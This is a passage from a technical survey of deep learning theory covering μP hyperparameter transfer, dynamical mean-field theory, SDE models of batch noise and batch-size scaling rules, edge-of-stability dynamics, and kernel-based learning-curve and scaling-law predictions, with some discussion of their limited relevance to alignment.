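The standard setup uses 1/n for the variance in the last row and one learning rate everywhere. In transformers, the architecture behind language models, μP also changes how attention scores are scaled. An attention layer scores the relevance of one word to another by the dot product of two vectors with d entries, which engineers conventionally divide by √d. Dividing by √d is right for unrelated vectors, but training makes the vectors related and their dot product then grows like d, so μP divides by d.

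### One typical neuron, followed through training

μP keeps the size of the changes steady, but it does not give the features that a network ends up with. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, calculated those with dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT). A number γ₀ in their equations sets how far features move. At γ₀ = 0 the network is a kernel method, at γ₀ = 1 it follows the limit that Yang and Hu had found, and larger values make training richer.

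The theory's order parameters are two kernels for each layer. The feature kernel Φ(t, s) is the product of a neuron's output on one training example at time t and its output on another at time s, averaged over the layer's neurons. The gradient kernel G is the same average for the error signals that reach the neurons from later layers. The neural tangent kernel is the sum over layers of each layer's Φ times the next layer's G, and here it changes during training.

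With one hidden layer, the typical neuron has an input total h for each training example and one output weight z:

h_μ(t) = u_μ + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ Σ_α Δ_α(s) K_μα φ′(h_α(s)) z(s) ds

z(t) = r + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ Σ_α Δ_α(s) φ(h_α(s)) ds

Here μ and α label training examples, K_μα is the similarity of two raw inputs, and Δ_α(s) is the error remaining on example α at time s. The Gaussian draws u and r represent the random initial weights, and the integrals add up the changes made by training. The rest of the network affects this neuron only through the errors. DMFT starts with a guess for the history of the kernels, which determines the tangent kernel and hence the errors over time. Bordelon and Pehlevan then draw many values of u and r, solve the two equations for each draw, and average over the resulting neurons to get the next guess.

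In deeper networks, u and r become random histories whose covariances are, respectively, the feature kernel of the layer below and the gradient kernel of the layer above. Extra terms appear because the same initial weights carry signals forwards and errors back.

For a linear network whose training inputs have nothing in common, the loop has an exact solution. If y is the size of the targets and Δ the size of the remaining error, then

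dΔ/dt = −2Δ √(1 + γ₀²(y − Δ)²).

With y = 1 and γ₀ = 0, the error falls at the constant rate of a kernel method and reaches 1% at time 2.3. With γ₀ = 3, learning speeds up as the network learns, and the error reaches 1% at time 0.97. The feature kernel starts with all its eigenvalues equal to 1 and grows only in the direction of the targets, where the eigenvalue rises to √(1 + γ₀²y²), or about 3.2, and becomes an outlier.

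Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the nonlinear theory on a network with three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. The predicted distributions of neuron inputs and the predicted kernels matched the measured ones, and agreement was already close to perfect at a width of about 500. They also trained convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels to tell boats from planes. Networks of different widths with the same γ₀ trained largely alike, but this experiment did not compare them with a solved theory.

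Their method is a physicist's calculation, not a full proof, and it assumes that the width is much larger than both the number of examples and the training time. Its computing time grows as the cube of the product of the number of examples and the number of time points. Ten images and 100 time points take on the order of 10⁹ operations, while all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 1,000 time points would take about 10²³. DMFT in this form can't forecast what a language model will learn, but it is useful for identifying which combinations of settings should leave training unchanged as a model grows.

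### Tuning a small model to train a large one

The learning rate and the initial scale of the weights are hyperparameters, settings that engineers choose before training. Finding good values takes many trial runs, which are too expensive with a very large model. In the standard setup, the best values for a small model do not carry over well to a large one. When Yang and colleagues widened an image classifier from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten. Under μP, the best rate for width 128 was also the best for width 8,192.

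They then tuned small models under μP, copied the settings to large ones without further tuning, and compared the results with conventional tuning or with published settings:

| Large model (parameters) | Small model | Cost of tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation (40 million) | 4 million | same as 5 trials on the large model | median score 35.33, against 35.00 for the 5 direct trials |
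| English–German translation (211 million) | 15 million | same as 3 trials on the large model | median score 26.34; direct tuning usually diverged |
| BERT-large, a language model (350 million) | 13 million | one training run of BERT-large | test loss 1.683, against 1.731 for published settings |
| GPT-3 (6.7 billion) | 40 million | 7% of the training run | validation loss 1.98, against 2.03 for original settings |

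Copying the settings without μP made training diverge every time in the two translation tests and the BERT test. On the larger translation task, the software's default settings, which its developers had presumably tuned heavily, still scored 26.40, slightly above the transferred median.

The GPT-3 comparison is the largest but the least clean. The μP model matched a GPT-3 model twice its size across the evaluations as a whole, though it did worse than a rerun of the original model at predicting the last word of a passage after seeing a few examples (74.7% against 77.1%). After finishing the experiments, Yang and colleagues found that the rerun had used a different kind of attention from the μP model. They had also trained the μP model at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging. Part of the gain may therefore come from something other than the transferred settings.

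Settings that control overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, don't transfer, since their best values depend on the size of the dataset as well as the model. The small model also can't be too small. Yang and colleagues suggest a width of at least 256 and 5,000 training steps.

### Depth, experts and new optimizers

Modern networks are deep as well as wide, but the original μP covers only width. Each of a transformer's L blocks adds a correction to a running state h. These corrections have to shrink as L grows, h → h + L^(−α) F(h), and theorists disagreed about α. A paper by Greg Yang and others argued that α = ½ works best in practice and that no choice of α makes settings transfer fully across depth. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later compared α = ½ with α = 1.

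Dey and colleagues argue for α = 1 using the same test for laziness as the previous section. Let each block be a product of two weights, F(h) = W₂W₁h. For L blocks together to change h by about 1, each has to contribute about 1/L, which requires the weights to move by about L^(α−1). The part of a block's contribution that is linear in these moves is then L^(−α) · L^(α−1) = 1/L. The part that comes from both weights moving at once is L^(−α) · L^(2α−2) = L^(α−2), which is L^(α−1) times the linear part. With α = ½ and 100 blocks this ratio is 0.1, and it goes to zero as the network deepens, so every block becomes lazy. With α = 1 the ratio is 1 at any depth. They call this version CompleteP.

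Only CompleteP transferred reliably across depth, in tests from 2 to 128 layers. In further training runs with models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than μP to reach a given loss at the best shape (32 layers) and 34.4% less at 179 layers, while α = ½ did worse than μP at both. The theory assumes a fixed amount of training data, whereas engineers train larger models on more data. The predictions also held in that setting, but the models were much less sensitive to the learning rate.

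Many of the largest language models use a mixture of experts, in which a layer contains many sub-networks and each token (word fragment) passes through only a few of them. Scaling these models also involves choosing the number of experts, their size and the fraction in use, and *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) still described extending μP to them as an open challenge. Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers*, used a DMFT calculation to extend CompleteP to these models. They found that the best learning rate and initial scale transferred across width, depth, number of experts and expert size, in runs of a billion tokens, which is short by current standards. The field hasn't settled on a rule, and *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proposes another, the maximally scale-stable parameterization.

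New optimizers need their own exponents. Muon, a recent alternative to Adam, replaces each layer's update with a matrix whose singular values are all about 1. Such a matrix doesn't lengthen the feature vector it acts on, so the effect of an update doesn't grow with width. *Extending μP* (2026) confirms by calculation and experiment that Muon needs no further width correction. Muon does still need a correction for depth. In *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026), a rule of the CompleteP type roughly preserved the best learning rate as models grew deeper, both for Muon and for a related optimizer, Shampoo. A rule modelled on Yang's earlier proposal for depth failed this test with Muon.

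### Who uses it

μP's developers included Microsoft researchers, who released a software package for it. Dey and several of his co-authors work at Cerebras, a maker of AI chips. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) takes the method further by tuning separate settings for different parts of a network and carrying them to a model with 7.2 billion parameters, trained on 143 billion tokens. It also warns that learning rates found at too small a scale are not the best ones for large models.

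*Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes the largest documented use of μP, in mixture-of-experts models with more than 100 billion parameters. The developers adopted it because a full search at that size would cost too much. They scaled only the width and the number of experts and kept the depth fixed, because they considered transfer across depth too unstable. The leading companies publish little about how they choose learning rates, so public documents give at best a lower bound on the method's use.

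Some people who train large models also have reservations about transferring training settings. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research that found that transfer works mainly early in training and that longer runs need adjustments to weight decay.

### Why copying works at practical widths

Transferring settings from a small model to a large one under μP is useful only because the best settings converge at widths where the loss has not. If the small model were close to its infinite-width limit, its settings would certainly transfer, but the large model would compute nearly the same function, so there would be no reason to train it. Yang and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that it is puzzling for the settings to converge before the loss, and left the question open.

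Learning rates may transfer well between widths partly because the loss curve is flat near its minimum. Suppose that at width n the loss is 1/n above its limit and the best learning rate is also off by a fraction 1/n. A learning rate that misses the best value by a fraction ε raises the loss by about ε². At n = 100, the small model's loss is then 0.01 above its limit, but copying its learning rate raises the large model's loss by only about 0.0001. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh et al., 2025) distinguishes this fast transfer, in which the extra loss from copying shrinks faster than the gap in performance, from weak transfer, in which the best settings are only guaranteed to agree eventually. The theorems about infinite width guarantee only weak transfer.

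Whether the best learning rate settles this early depends on the problem. Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that training has a low-dimensional structure, in which the few directions that most affect the loss settle at small widths and determine the best settings, while the many remaining directions account for the gains from extra width. Simon and colleagues cite this work, along with papers by Noci and colleagues (2024) and Hayou (2025), as evidence that a few spectral statistics stabilize quickly under μP and approximately fix the best hyperparameters. This is plausible because gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate is too large for the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix. If the sharpness stops changing with width, so does the largest stable learning rate. But this evidence is not a derivation, so an engineer can't calculate in advance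 how small a test model can be.

In some experiments, the learning rate mattered little. Ghosh and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with Muon and found that the best learning rate changed noticeably with width, but the loss curves were so flat that copying the wrong rate barely raised the loss. In such cases, a good result after copying is weaker evidence for the theory than in the translation tests, where copying without μP made training diverge.

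### The dispute over usefulness

Simon and colleagues consider hyperparameter transfer one of the main signs that a theory of deep learning is emerging. They argue that a theory of one component can be useful without a theory of the whole, and cite scaling rules and new optimizers as examples. This is their reply to critics who say that theorists understand only objects far simpler than a language model.

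A reviewer on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, found it ironic that such a confident paper pointed to such weak applications. The reviewer complained that theorists had mostly produced more theory and explained results that experimenters already had. The reviewer considered hyperparameter scaling the notable exception, but thought researchers could have found it by experiment or from simple toy models. Engineers who trained language models had also told the reviewer that academic theory of this sort was no use to them.

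Within days the reviewer partly retracted this, having read further and realized that μP grew out of earlier work at Google on how signals pass through random networks, rather than being one brilliant individual's invention. The reviewer concluded that at least one tradition in the field had made cumulative progress, with predictions confirmed in practice. The reviewer now recommends this tradition to mathematically inclined newcomers, but still sees no theory that explains why large networks generalize or which features they learn.

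The point about toy models is fair for width. The derivation above needed only three requirements and a dot product, and Dey and colleagues mention two groups who reached similar width rules by normalizing layers and learning rates. The general theory added the proof that the alternatives fail. Depth is a better case for theory, since informal reasoning there pointed both ways. Yang and his co-authors favoured α = ½ because of a heuristic about feature diversity, whereas DMFT calculations by Bordelon and others had favoured α = 1, and the experiments supported α = 1. Even so, Dey and colleagues call their own explanation heuristic.

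Another objection, from a separate discussion on the same forum, is that results about wide networks hardly depend on the data. A law that holds both for a network trained on books and for one trained on random noise can't explain behaviour that only sensible data produce. A defender replied that this is true of the classical kernel results but not of mean-field theory, whose equations include the data. The critic answered that the theory takes the data distribution as given and derives the network from it, without adding any understanding of the distribution.

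Both are right about different results. The exponents of μP do not depend on the data, so they carry over from image classifiers to language models but cannot be used to tell what either has learned. The DMFT equations explicitly include the inputs and targets, which in the solved linear example determine the direction in which features grow. But a theorist still has to supply a description of the data, and nobody has a good one for human language. Simon and colleagues accept that deep learning needs a theory of data as well as one of training.

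Neither side claims that μP helps with alignment. In a reply to a comment, the reviewer wrote that μP has no relevance to safety by itself, except that it might stop people from using the kernel limit as their model of a neural network. None of the transfer experiments concerned an alignment problem, and μP has not yet been useful for alignment by the standard set out at the start.

### Field theory and renormalization for interpretability

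Some physicists hope for a more direct contribution to interpretability. A proposal on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, recommends quantum field theory, physicists' framework for interacting particles. Neurons behave like non-interacting particles in the kernel type of limit, but they interact at finite width. One can add these interactions as a series of corrections in powers of one over the width. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book by Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin, calculates such corrections and finds that they grow with the ratio of depth to width.

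Physicists use renormalization to remove detail that does not matter at the scale they are studying, adjusting the remaining quantities to compensate. Each layer of a network could count as a step to a coarser scale, as when an image classifier combines curve detectors into cat detectors. One proposal is to apply renormalization to the features that interpretability researchers extract from trained models, so that the many pathways that cancel one another drop out and only the meaningful ones remain.

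Little has been shown on trained networks. The proposal cites experiments by Berman and colleagues on MNIST digits, in which a renormalized description predicted much better than the plain kernel limit. It describes the result as unlikely to extend far beyond MNIST, because a method that uses only Gaussian statistics can learn to recognize digits, so the task does not require rich features. It calls its further research questions wildly speculative. It also leaves open what should count as a scale, since some researchers coarse-grain from layer to layer and others by the resolution of the input.

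Calculations by Bordelon and Pehlevan give another reason for caution. They expanded their own theory around the kernel limit, much as the field theorists do, and found that the kernel changes by a fraction of about γ₀² times the depth. In a linear network with five hidden layers and γ₀ = 1, this expansion no longer tracked training, although the full DMFT solution did. A series of small corrections to a network that learns no features is therefore a doubtful starting point for interpreting one that has learned many. The proposal acknowledges this risk and expresses hope for a field theory that does not rely on small corrections, but it does not yet provide one that can be applied to a language model.

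## Noise in training modelled by stochastic differential equations

μP adjusts the learning rate to a network's width, but engineers also have to adjust it to the batch size, the number of training examples in each step. Large batches are attractive because many chips can share the work of one step. They also make the gradient less noisy. The stochastic differential equation (SDE) for training gives a rule for how the learning rate should respond.

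### From one update to an equation

Let Σ be the covariance of the gradient on a single random example. Averaging over B independent examples divides that covariance by B. One step therefore moves the weights by −η∇L on average, with covariance η²Σ/B.

Now count each step as taking η units of time, so that a short interval dt contains dt/η steps. The average movements add up to −∇L dt. The covariances of independent errors also add up, to (dt/η) · η²Σ/B = (η/B)Σ dt. By the central limit theorem, the path approaches

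dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) Σ(θ)^½ dW

when the steps are small. This is the equation from the opening section with the batch size written out. The learning rate and the batch size appear only as the ratio η/B. One unit of time also uses up B/η examples, so two runs with the same ratio follow the same equation and, after the same amount of data, have reached the same point in it. If the batch grows from 256 to 1,024, the learning rate should grow from 0.1 to 0.4. This is the linear scaling rule.

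An older argument keeps the covariance of a single step, η²Σ/B, constant as the batch size changes. The learning rate then grows with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size raises a learning rate of 0.1 only to 0.2. This argument does not account for larger batches needing fewer steps to get through the same data.

### The linear rule on ImageNet

Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, tested the linear rule at Facebook on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained the same image network for 90 passes through the data at every batch size:

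| Batch size | Learning rate | How they set it | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | baseline | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | linear rule, with gradual warmup | 23.74% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | linear rule, no warmup | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 | square-root rule, with gradual warmup | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | unchanged | 41.67% |

Gradual warmup means raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 3.2 over the first five passes, because the network changes too quickly at the start for large steps. The larger batch cut training from 29 hours on 8 chips to one hour on 256. At batch sizes above 8,192 the error rose, and beyond 65,536 training diverged.

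This is strong evidence for the rule but weaker evidence for the SDE. The rule predates the SDE explanation, and Goyal and colleagues justified it without any noise, by arguing that if the gradient barely changes over k small steps, one step k times as long has the same effect. *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (Li, Malladi and Arora, 2021) also constructed an example in which the linear rule works at every batch size although the SDE is wrong. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) tested the SDE more directly. It derived from the SDE that the best batch size should grow in proportion to the learning rate, then found a clear linear trend in experiments.

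### The square-root rule for adaptive optimizers

Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Suppose an entry has true value g and its noise on a single example has standard deviation s. If the noise in the average over a batch of B examples is much larger than g, Adam divides by about s/√B. With learning rate η, each step then moves the weight by η√B·g/s on average, with variance η². Over N examples, or N/B steps, the total movement is Nηg/(s√B) on average and its variance is Nη²/B. Both stay the same if η/√B does, so the learning rate should double when the batch size rises from 256 to 1,024.

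*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) proved this for general losses. Adam's running averages must also cover the same amount of data as before, and therefore fewer steps. If β is the fraction of the old average that Adam keeps at each step, then 1 − β must quadruple when the batch does, so β = 0.9 becomes 0.6. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at batch 8,192 was within 3 percentage points of accuracy at batch 256. Larger image models differed by at most 1.5 points, and language models by at most 0.5 in perplexity, a measure of how well they predict the next word.

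Later tests of the square-root rule on language models have given conflicting results. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, retuned Adam at each batch size on a model with 30 million parameters. The square-root rule multiplies the learning rate by 32 between batch sizes 1 and 1,024, but a factor of about 3 worked better. They did find it crucial to average squared gradients over the same number of tokens at every batch size, as the SDE prescribes. By contrast, *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* reports that learning rates carried over between batch sizes only with the square-root rule, which it also extends to weight decay. According to *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the best learning rate rises with batch size, then falls once the batch is large enough for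 the true gradient to outweigh the noise.

*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) reports the most extensive search over scaling rules, using the Muon optimizer. It derives a linear rule from an SDE and a square-root rule from a bound on how fast training converges, then compares them with 216 possible rules for language modelling and 648 for images. No rule was best in both. In language modelling, both derived rules did worse than leaving the settings unchanged once batches reached a million tokens. The best rule there kept the learning rate fixed and raised weight decay in proportion to the batch size. On images, the square-root rule performed nearly as well as full retuning.

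They trace the problem to differences between directions in weight space. In a simplified model, the best learning rate grows like the square root of the batch size in flat, noisy directions and almost linearly in sharp, less noisy ones, so no single exponent works for all directions. To test this on a language model, they increased the batch size 16-fold partway through training, but kept small-batch updates in the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions. This closed between 35% and 59.5% of the resulting gap in loss over the next 8% of training. Keeping small-batch updates in 768 random directions instead changed the gap by at most 3%.

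### When the equation is a good approximation

The SDE's error can be calculated exactly for a single weight θ with loss ½Sθ², where S is the curvature. Suppose the learning rate is η and the gradient noise has variance s²/B at batch size B. Under the SDE, θ fluctuates around zero with long-run variance ηs²/(2BS). The exact variance under stochastic gradient descent is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ηS/2). The SDE's variance is therefore about 5% too low at ηS = 0.1 and half the true value at ηS = 1, and the true variance grows without limit as ηS approaches 2. Whether a learning rate is small enough for the SDE to be accurate thus depends on the curvature.

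*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) supplies the mathematical foundation by proving that the SDE is a weak approximation of real training. This means that the average of any smooth function of the weights over many runs differs between the two by at most Cη. Because the constant C is unknown, the theorem can't be used to determine whether η = 0.1 is small enough for a particular network.

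Simulating the SDE directly takes too much computation, so Li and colleagues devised an algorithm, SVAG, to test whether the SDE describes ordinary training. SVAG combines the gradients of two independent batches with weights (1 + √(2l−1))/2 and (1 − √(2l−1))/2, and divides the learning rate by l. The weights add up to 1, which preserves the average gradient, and their squares add up to l, which makes the noise covariance l times larger. The product of learning rate and noise covariance therefore stays the same. Ordinary training is the case l = 1, and SVAG provably approaches the SDE as l grows. If the results change with l, the SDE does not describe ordinary training.

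On CIFAR-10 with batch 128 and η = 0.8, SVAG's accuracy hardly changed as l rose to 32. With batch 1,024 and η = 6.4, SVAG converged to a different trajectory from ordinary training. Li and colleagues had predicted this failure from runs at smaller batches. A step of size η has an average squared length of η²(N + G), where N is the noise variance and G is the squared norm of the true gradient, but the SDE keeps only N. For networks with normalization layers, Li and colleagues showed that the linear scaling rule must break down when the batch grows by a factor of more than about 2(1 + N/G). If N is nine times G, the limit is a 20-fold increase.

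*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) objects that two algorithms with the same SDE can resemble each other even when the SDE is not the right model of either. The convergence theorem answers this objection for very large l, but the experiments only went up to l = 32, and to l = 8 for Adam, so the objection still partly applies.

Researchers also disagree about whether gradient noise has heavy tails, meaning that very large errors occur much more often than under a Gaussian. Some reported that it does and proposed equations with sudden jumps. Li and colleagues proved that the measurement behind one of these reports can also label Gaussian noise as heavy-tailed. They then trained a network on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of gradient. Ordinary random batches gave 89.4% test accuracy, the full gradient plus artificial Gaussian noise of the same covariance gave 89.3%, and the full gradient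 alone gave 75.5%. On this task, accuracy depended heavily on the covariance of the noise and very little on the exact shape of its distribution. Malladi and colleagues still consider it an open question whether real gradient noise has heavy tails.

### The edge of stability

Even without noise, the small-step approximation leaves out much of what happens in training. On the loss ½Sθ², gradient descent with step size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηS at each step. With η = 0.01 and S = 190, the factor is −0.9, and θ bounces from side to side while shrinking. With S = 210 it is −1.1, and the bounces grow. The threshold is S = 2/η, which is 200 here. This suggests that successful training should keep the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, safely below 2/η.

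The sharpness typically climbs to the threshold and stays there, which researchers call the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an image transformer trained on the full gradient at η = 0.01. Its sharpness reached the threshold of 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction and the loss rose, but then the sharpness dropped below 200 and the oscillations died down. This cycle repeated while the loss fell over the long run. Why sharpness rises remains unexplained for realistic networks.

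An equation derived for vanishing step size can't reproduce this behaviour. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that 2/η goes to infinity as η goes to zero, so the sharpness never reaches it. Adding the SDE's noise term doesn't help, because the term vanishes when the batch is the whole dataset. The SDE is still popular, though. For example, *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) ignores finite-step effects for simplicity and analyzes only the SDE.

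### Self-stabilization and averaged equations

Damian and others explained the return to stability with one more term in the Taylor expansion than theorists usually keep. Let w be the centre of the oscillation, u the sharpest direction and x the current displacement along it. The gradient at the displaced point is

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xS(w)u + ½x²∇S(w).

The middle term produces the bouncing. The last term is the gradient of the sharpness, so every step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness, by an amount that grows as x². Larger oscillations therefore reduce the sharpness faster, until it falls below the threshold.

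Cohen and colleagues average over the oscillations. The displacement x averages to zero, but x² averages to some variance σ², which leaves

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)].

Requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η determines σ² uniquely: σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L)/‖∇S‖². The resulting equation, called a central flow, measures time in steps and has no constants to fit. It is equivalent to removing the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness. When the sharpness is below 2/η, the penalty disappears and the equation describes ordinary small-step descent.

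They tested these equations on six architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, using small image and sorting tasks. The averaged path generally stayed close to the real weights throughout training, whereas the small-step path drifted away. The averaged path also matched the smoothed loss curve and the measured size of the oscillations. In a version for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, removing the sharpness penalty led the path into sharper regions, where steps were smaller and training was slower.

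The central flow matches real training less well at large learning rates and with functions with sharp corners, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. At the largest learning rates, real training sometimes diverges when the central flow does not. The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training without momentum, and the flow takes too much computation to run on large networks. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* makes part of the derivation more rigorous, and *Edge Flow* (2026) adds an equation for the size of the oscillations, which reproduces the rise and fall of the sharpness that the central flow averages out.

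### Do noisy steps favour flat solutions?

The same term in the expansion supports a long-standing claim that batch noise steers training towards flat solutions, those with low sharpness. Batch noise also makes the weights fluctuate around their average path, and a fluctuation of variance σ² in a sharp direction again adds ½σ²∇S to the average gradient. In the one-weight example, σ² is proportional to η/B, so larger learning rates and smaller batches should favour flat solutions more strongly. Simon and colleagues cite experiments that agree, although the proofs cover only simplified settings.

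Flatness can determine which of several equally good solutions training reaches. For example, a network with two weights that computes f(x) = abx and is trained to output x fits perfectly whenever ab = 1. With the loss ½(ab − 1)², the sharpness at such a solution is a² + b², which is 2 for a = b = 1 and about 16 for a = 4, b = 0.25. At learning rate η = 0.2, the stability threshold 2/η is 10, so gradient descent can settle at the first solution but not at the second.

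Yet the two solutions compute the same function, so the flatter one is no better on new inputs. Keskar and others had blamed sharp solutions for the poorer test accuracy of large-batch training, and in 2017 Dinh and others argued against this with a similar point about larger networks. Experiments on whether noise improves test accuracy have given mixed results. Noise added 14 points in Li and colleagues' comparison, but Goyal and colleagues found no loss of accuracy up to a batch size of 8,192 once they had fixed problems early in training. Marek and colleagues cite an argument by Vyas and others that noise brings no similar benefit when a model sees its data only once, as is common for language models.

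Alignment researchers would like to know which of several networks with the same training loss a run will produce. The studies in this section measure loss, accuracy and training speed, and none applies the equations to that problem. Cohen and colleagues note that their theory gives the strength of the sharpness penalty but not its effect on what the network learns. Simon and colleagues list that effect among the field's open problems.

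## Random matrix models of learning curves and scaling laws

Before paying for a large training run, developers usually predict how good the model will be by extrapolating from smaller runs. Under scaling laws, the loss on new data falls as a power of the amount of training data, the number of parameters and the total computation. Simon and colleagues describe the final loss within one family of architectures as a function of those three quantities alone. Halving the part of the loss that more data can remove takes 32 times as much data if the exponent is 0.2, and 1,024 times if it is 0.1. Engineers find the exponent by fitting a line to measurements, but theorists can calculate it for kernel regression.

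### How a kernel spends its examples

A kernel can be written as a sum over modes, K(x, x′) = Σ λᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′). Each mode φᵢ is a function of the input, uncorrelated with the other modes, and its eigenvalue λᵢ is its weight in the kernel. The target function is a sum of the same modes with coefficients vᵢ. After training on n examples, a kernel method has on average learned a fraction Lᵢ of each coefficient.

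To find Lᵢ, let φᵢ be the vector of mode i's values on the n training inputs and K the matrix of kernel values between those inputs, so that K = Σ λᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ. If the target is mode i itself and the kernel fits the training data exactly, the learned function contains the fraction λᵢφᵢᵀK⁻¹φᵢ of it. These fractions sum over all modes to the trace of K⁻¹K, which is n. Because this total depends only on the number of training examples, a kernel that is better at learning some functions must be worse at learning others.

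Next, separate mode i from the rest of the table, K₋ᵢ. A standard identity for matrix inverses turns the fraction into λᵢs/(1 + λᵢs), with s = φᵢᵀK₋ᵢ⁻¹φᵢ. Random matrix theory supplies the remaining step. If the modes' values on random inputs behave like independent Gaussian numbers, s is close to the trace of K₋ᵢ⁻¹, and leaving out one mode among very many barely changes that trace. So s is nearly the same for every mode. Writing κ for 1/s gives

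Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), with κ fixed by Σ Lᵢ = n.

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) derives the formula by this kind of argument. The sum rule is exact, while the common κ is an approximation. A ridge penalty δ, which discourages large coefficients, lowers the sum of the fractions to n − δ/κ.

The learned coefficients also vary from one training set to another, with variance E·Lᵢ²/n, where E is the test error itself. For labels without noise, adding the average shortfall and this variance gives E = Σ(1−Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + (E/n)ΣLᵢ², and therefore

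E = Σ(1−Lᵢ)²vᵢ² / (1 − ΣLᵢ²/n).

Suppose λᵢ = 1/i². With 10 examples, κ is 0.022, and the kernel learns 98% of the first mode, 64% of the fifth, 31% of the tenth and 10% of the twentieth. With 100 examples, it learns 98% of the tenth. If the target has vᵢ² = i^(−1.5), the test error is 47% of the target's variance at 10 examples, 16% at 100 and 5% at 1,000, so it falls roughly as n^(−0.5). The error follows a power law because the target's weights vᵢ² do. The kernel has mostly learned the modes up to about number n, and the weights of the remaining modes add up to about 2/√n.

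The formula also shows that training on a few examples can give a higher test error than training on none. This happens when the whole target is a single mode with λᵢ below Σλⱼ²/(2Σλⱼ), because kernel regression wrongly fits part of the target with modes that have larger eigenvalues. In this example the threshold is 0.33, so it happens for every mode except the first.

### Tests on real data

*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) derives an equivalent formula using the replica method from spin-glass theory. The formula closely matched the measured error of kernel regression on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Telling 0s from 1s took fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s, although the kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, because the labels for 0 and 1 had more of their weight in the modes with the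 largest eigenvalues. With noisy labels, the error rose to a peak before falling again as data grew, as the formula predicts.

For these predictions, they computed the modes from the dataset and used its labels, which tested the formula but not whether results can be forecast in advance. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, predicted test error from the training set alone. In the theory, the training error equals the test error multiplied by (δ/(nκ))², and κ can be estimated as one over the trace of (K + δI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Dividing the training error by that factor predicts the test error. This estimator dates from 1978, and they proved that it works whenever a local version of the Marchenko–Pastur law holds.

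They tested it on tangent kernels taken from standard image networks with up to 101 layers, some with random weights and some pretrained on ImageNet. More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms. An older measure based on the size of the fitted coefficients had the wrong sign, rising as the true error fell. They also estimated how fast the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients decay, and from these two rates they predicted the exponent of the learning curve:

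| Images | Kernel | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | random weights | 0.195 | 0.166 |
| Fashion-MNIST | pretrained | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10 | random weights | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10 | pretrained | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100 | random weights | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | pretrained | 0.128 | 0.124 |
| Food-101 | pretrained | 0.087 | 0.099 |

On CIFAR-100, halving the error would take about 270 times as much data with the pretrained kernel and 2⁷¹ times as much with the random one. The pretrained kernels did better because the labels were more concentrated in their top modes. Their eigenvalues decayed more slowly than the random kernels', so pretraining did not help by simplifying the data to a few important directions.

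In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) avoided computing the modes. For a kernel that depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, they proposed that the modes are approximately Hermite polynomials in the data's principal directions. The eigenvalue is then a constant set by the polynomial's total degree, times the variance of each direction raised to the polynomial's degree in that direction. If two directions have variances 0.5 and 0.1, the product of the two directions has an eigenvalue of 0.05 times the degree-two constant, while the quadratic in the lower-variance direction has 0.01 times that constant, so the kernel learns the product first.

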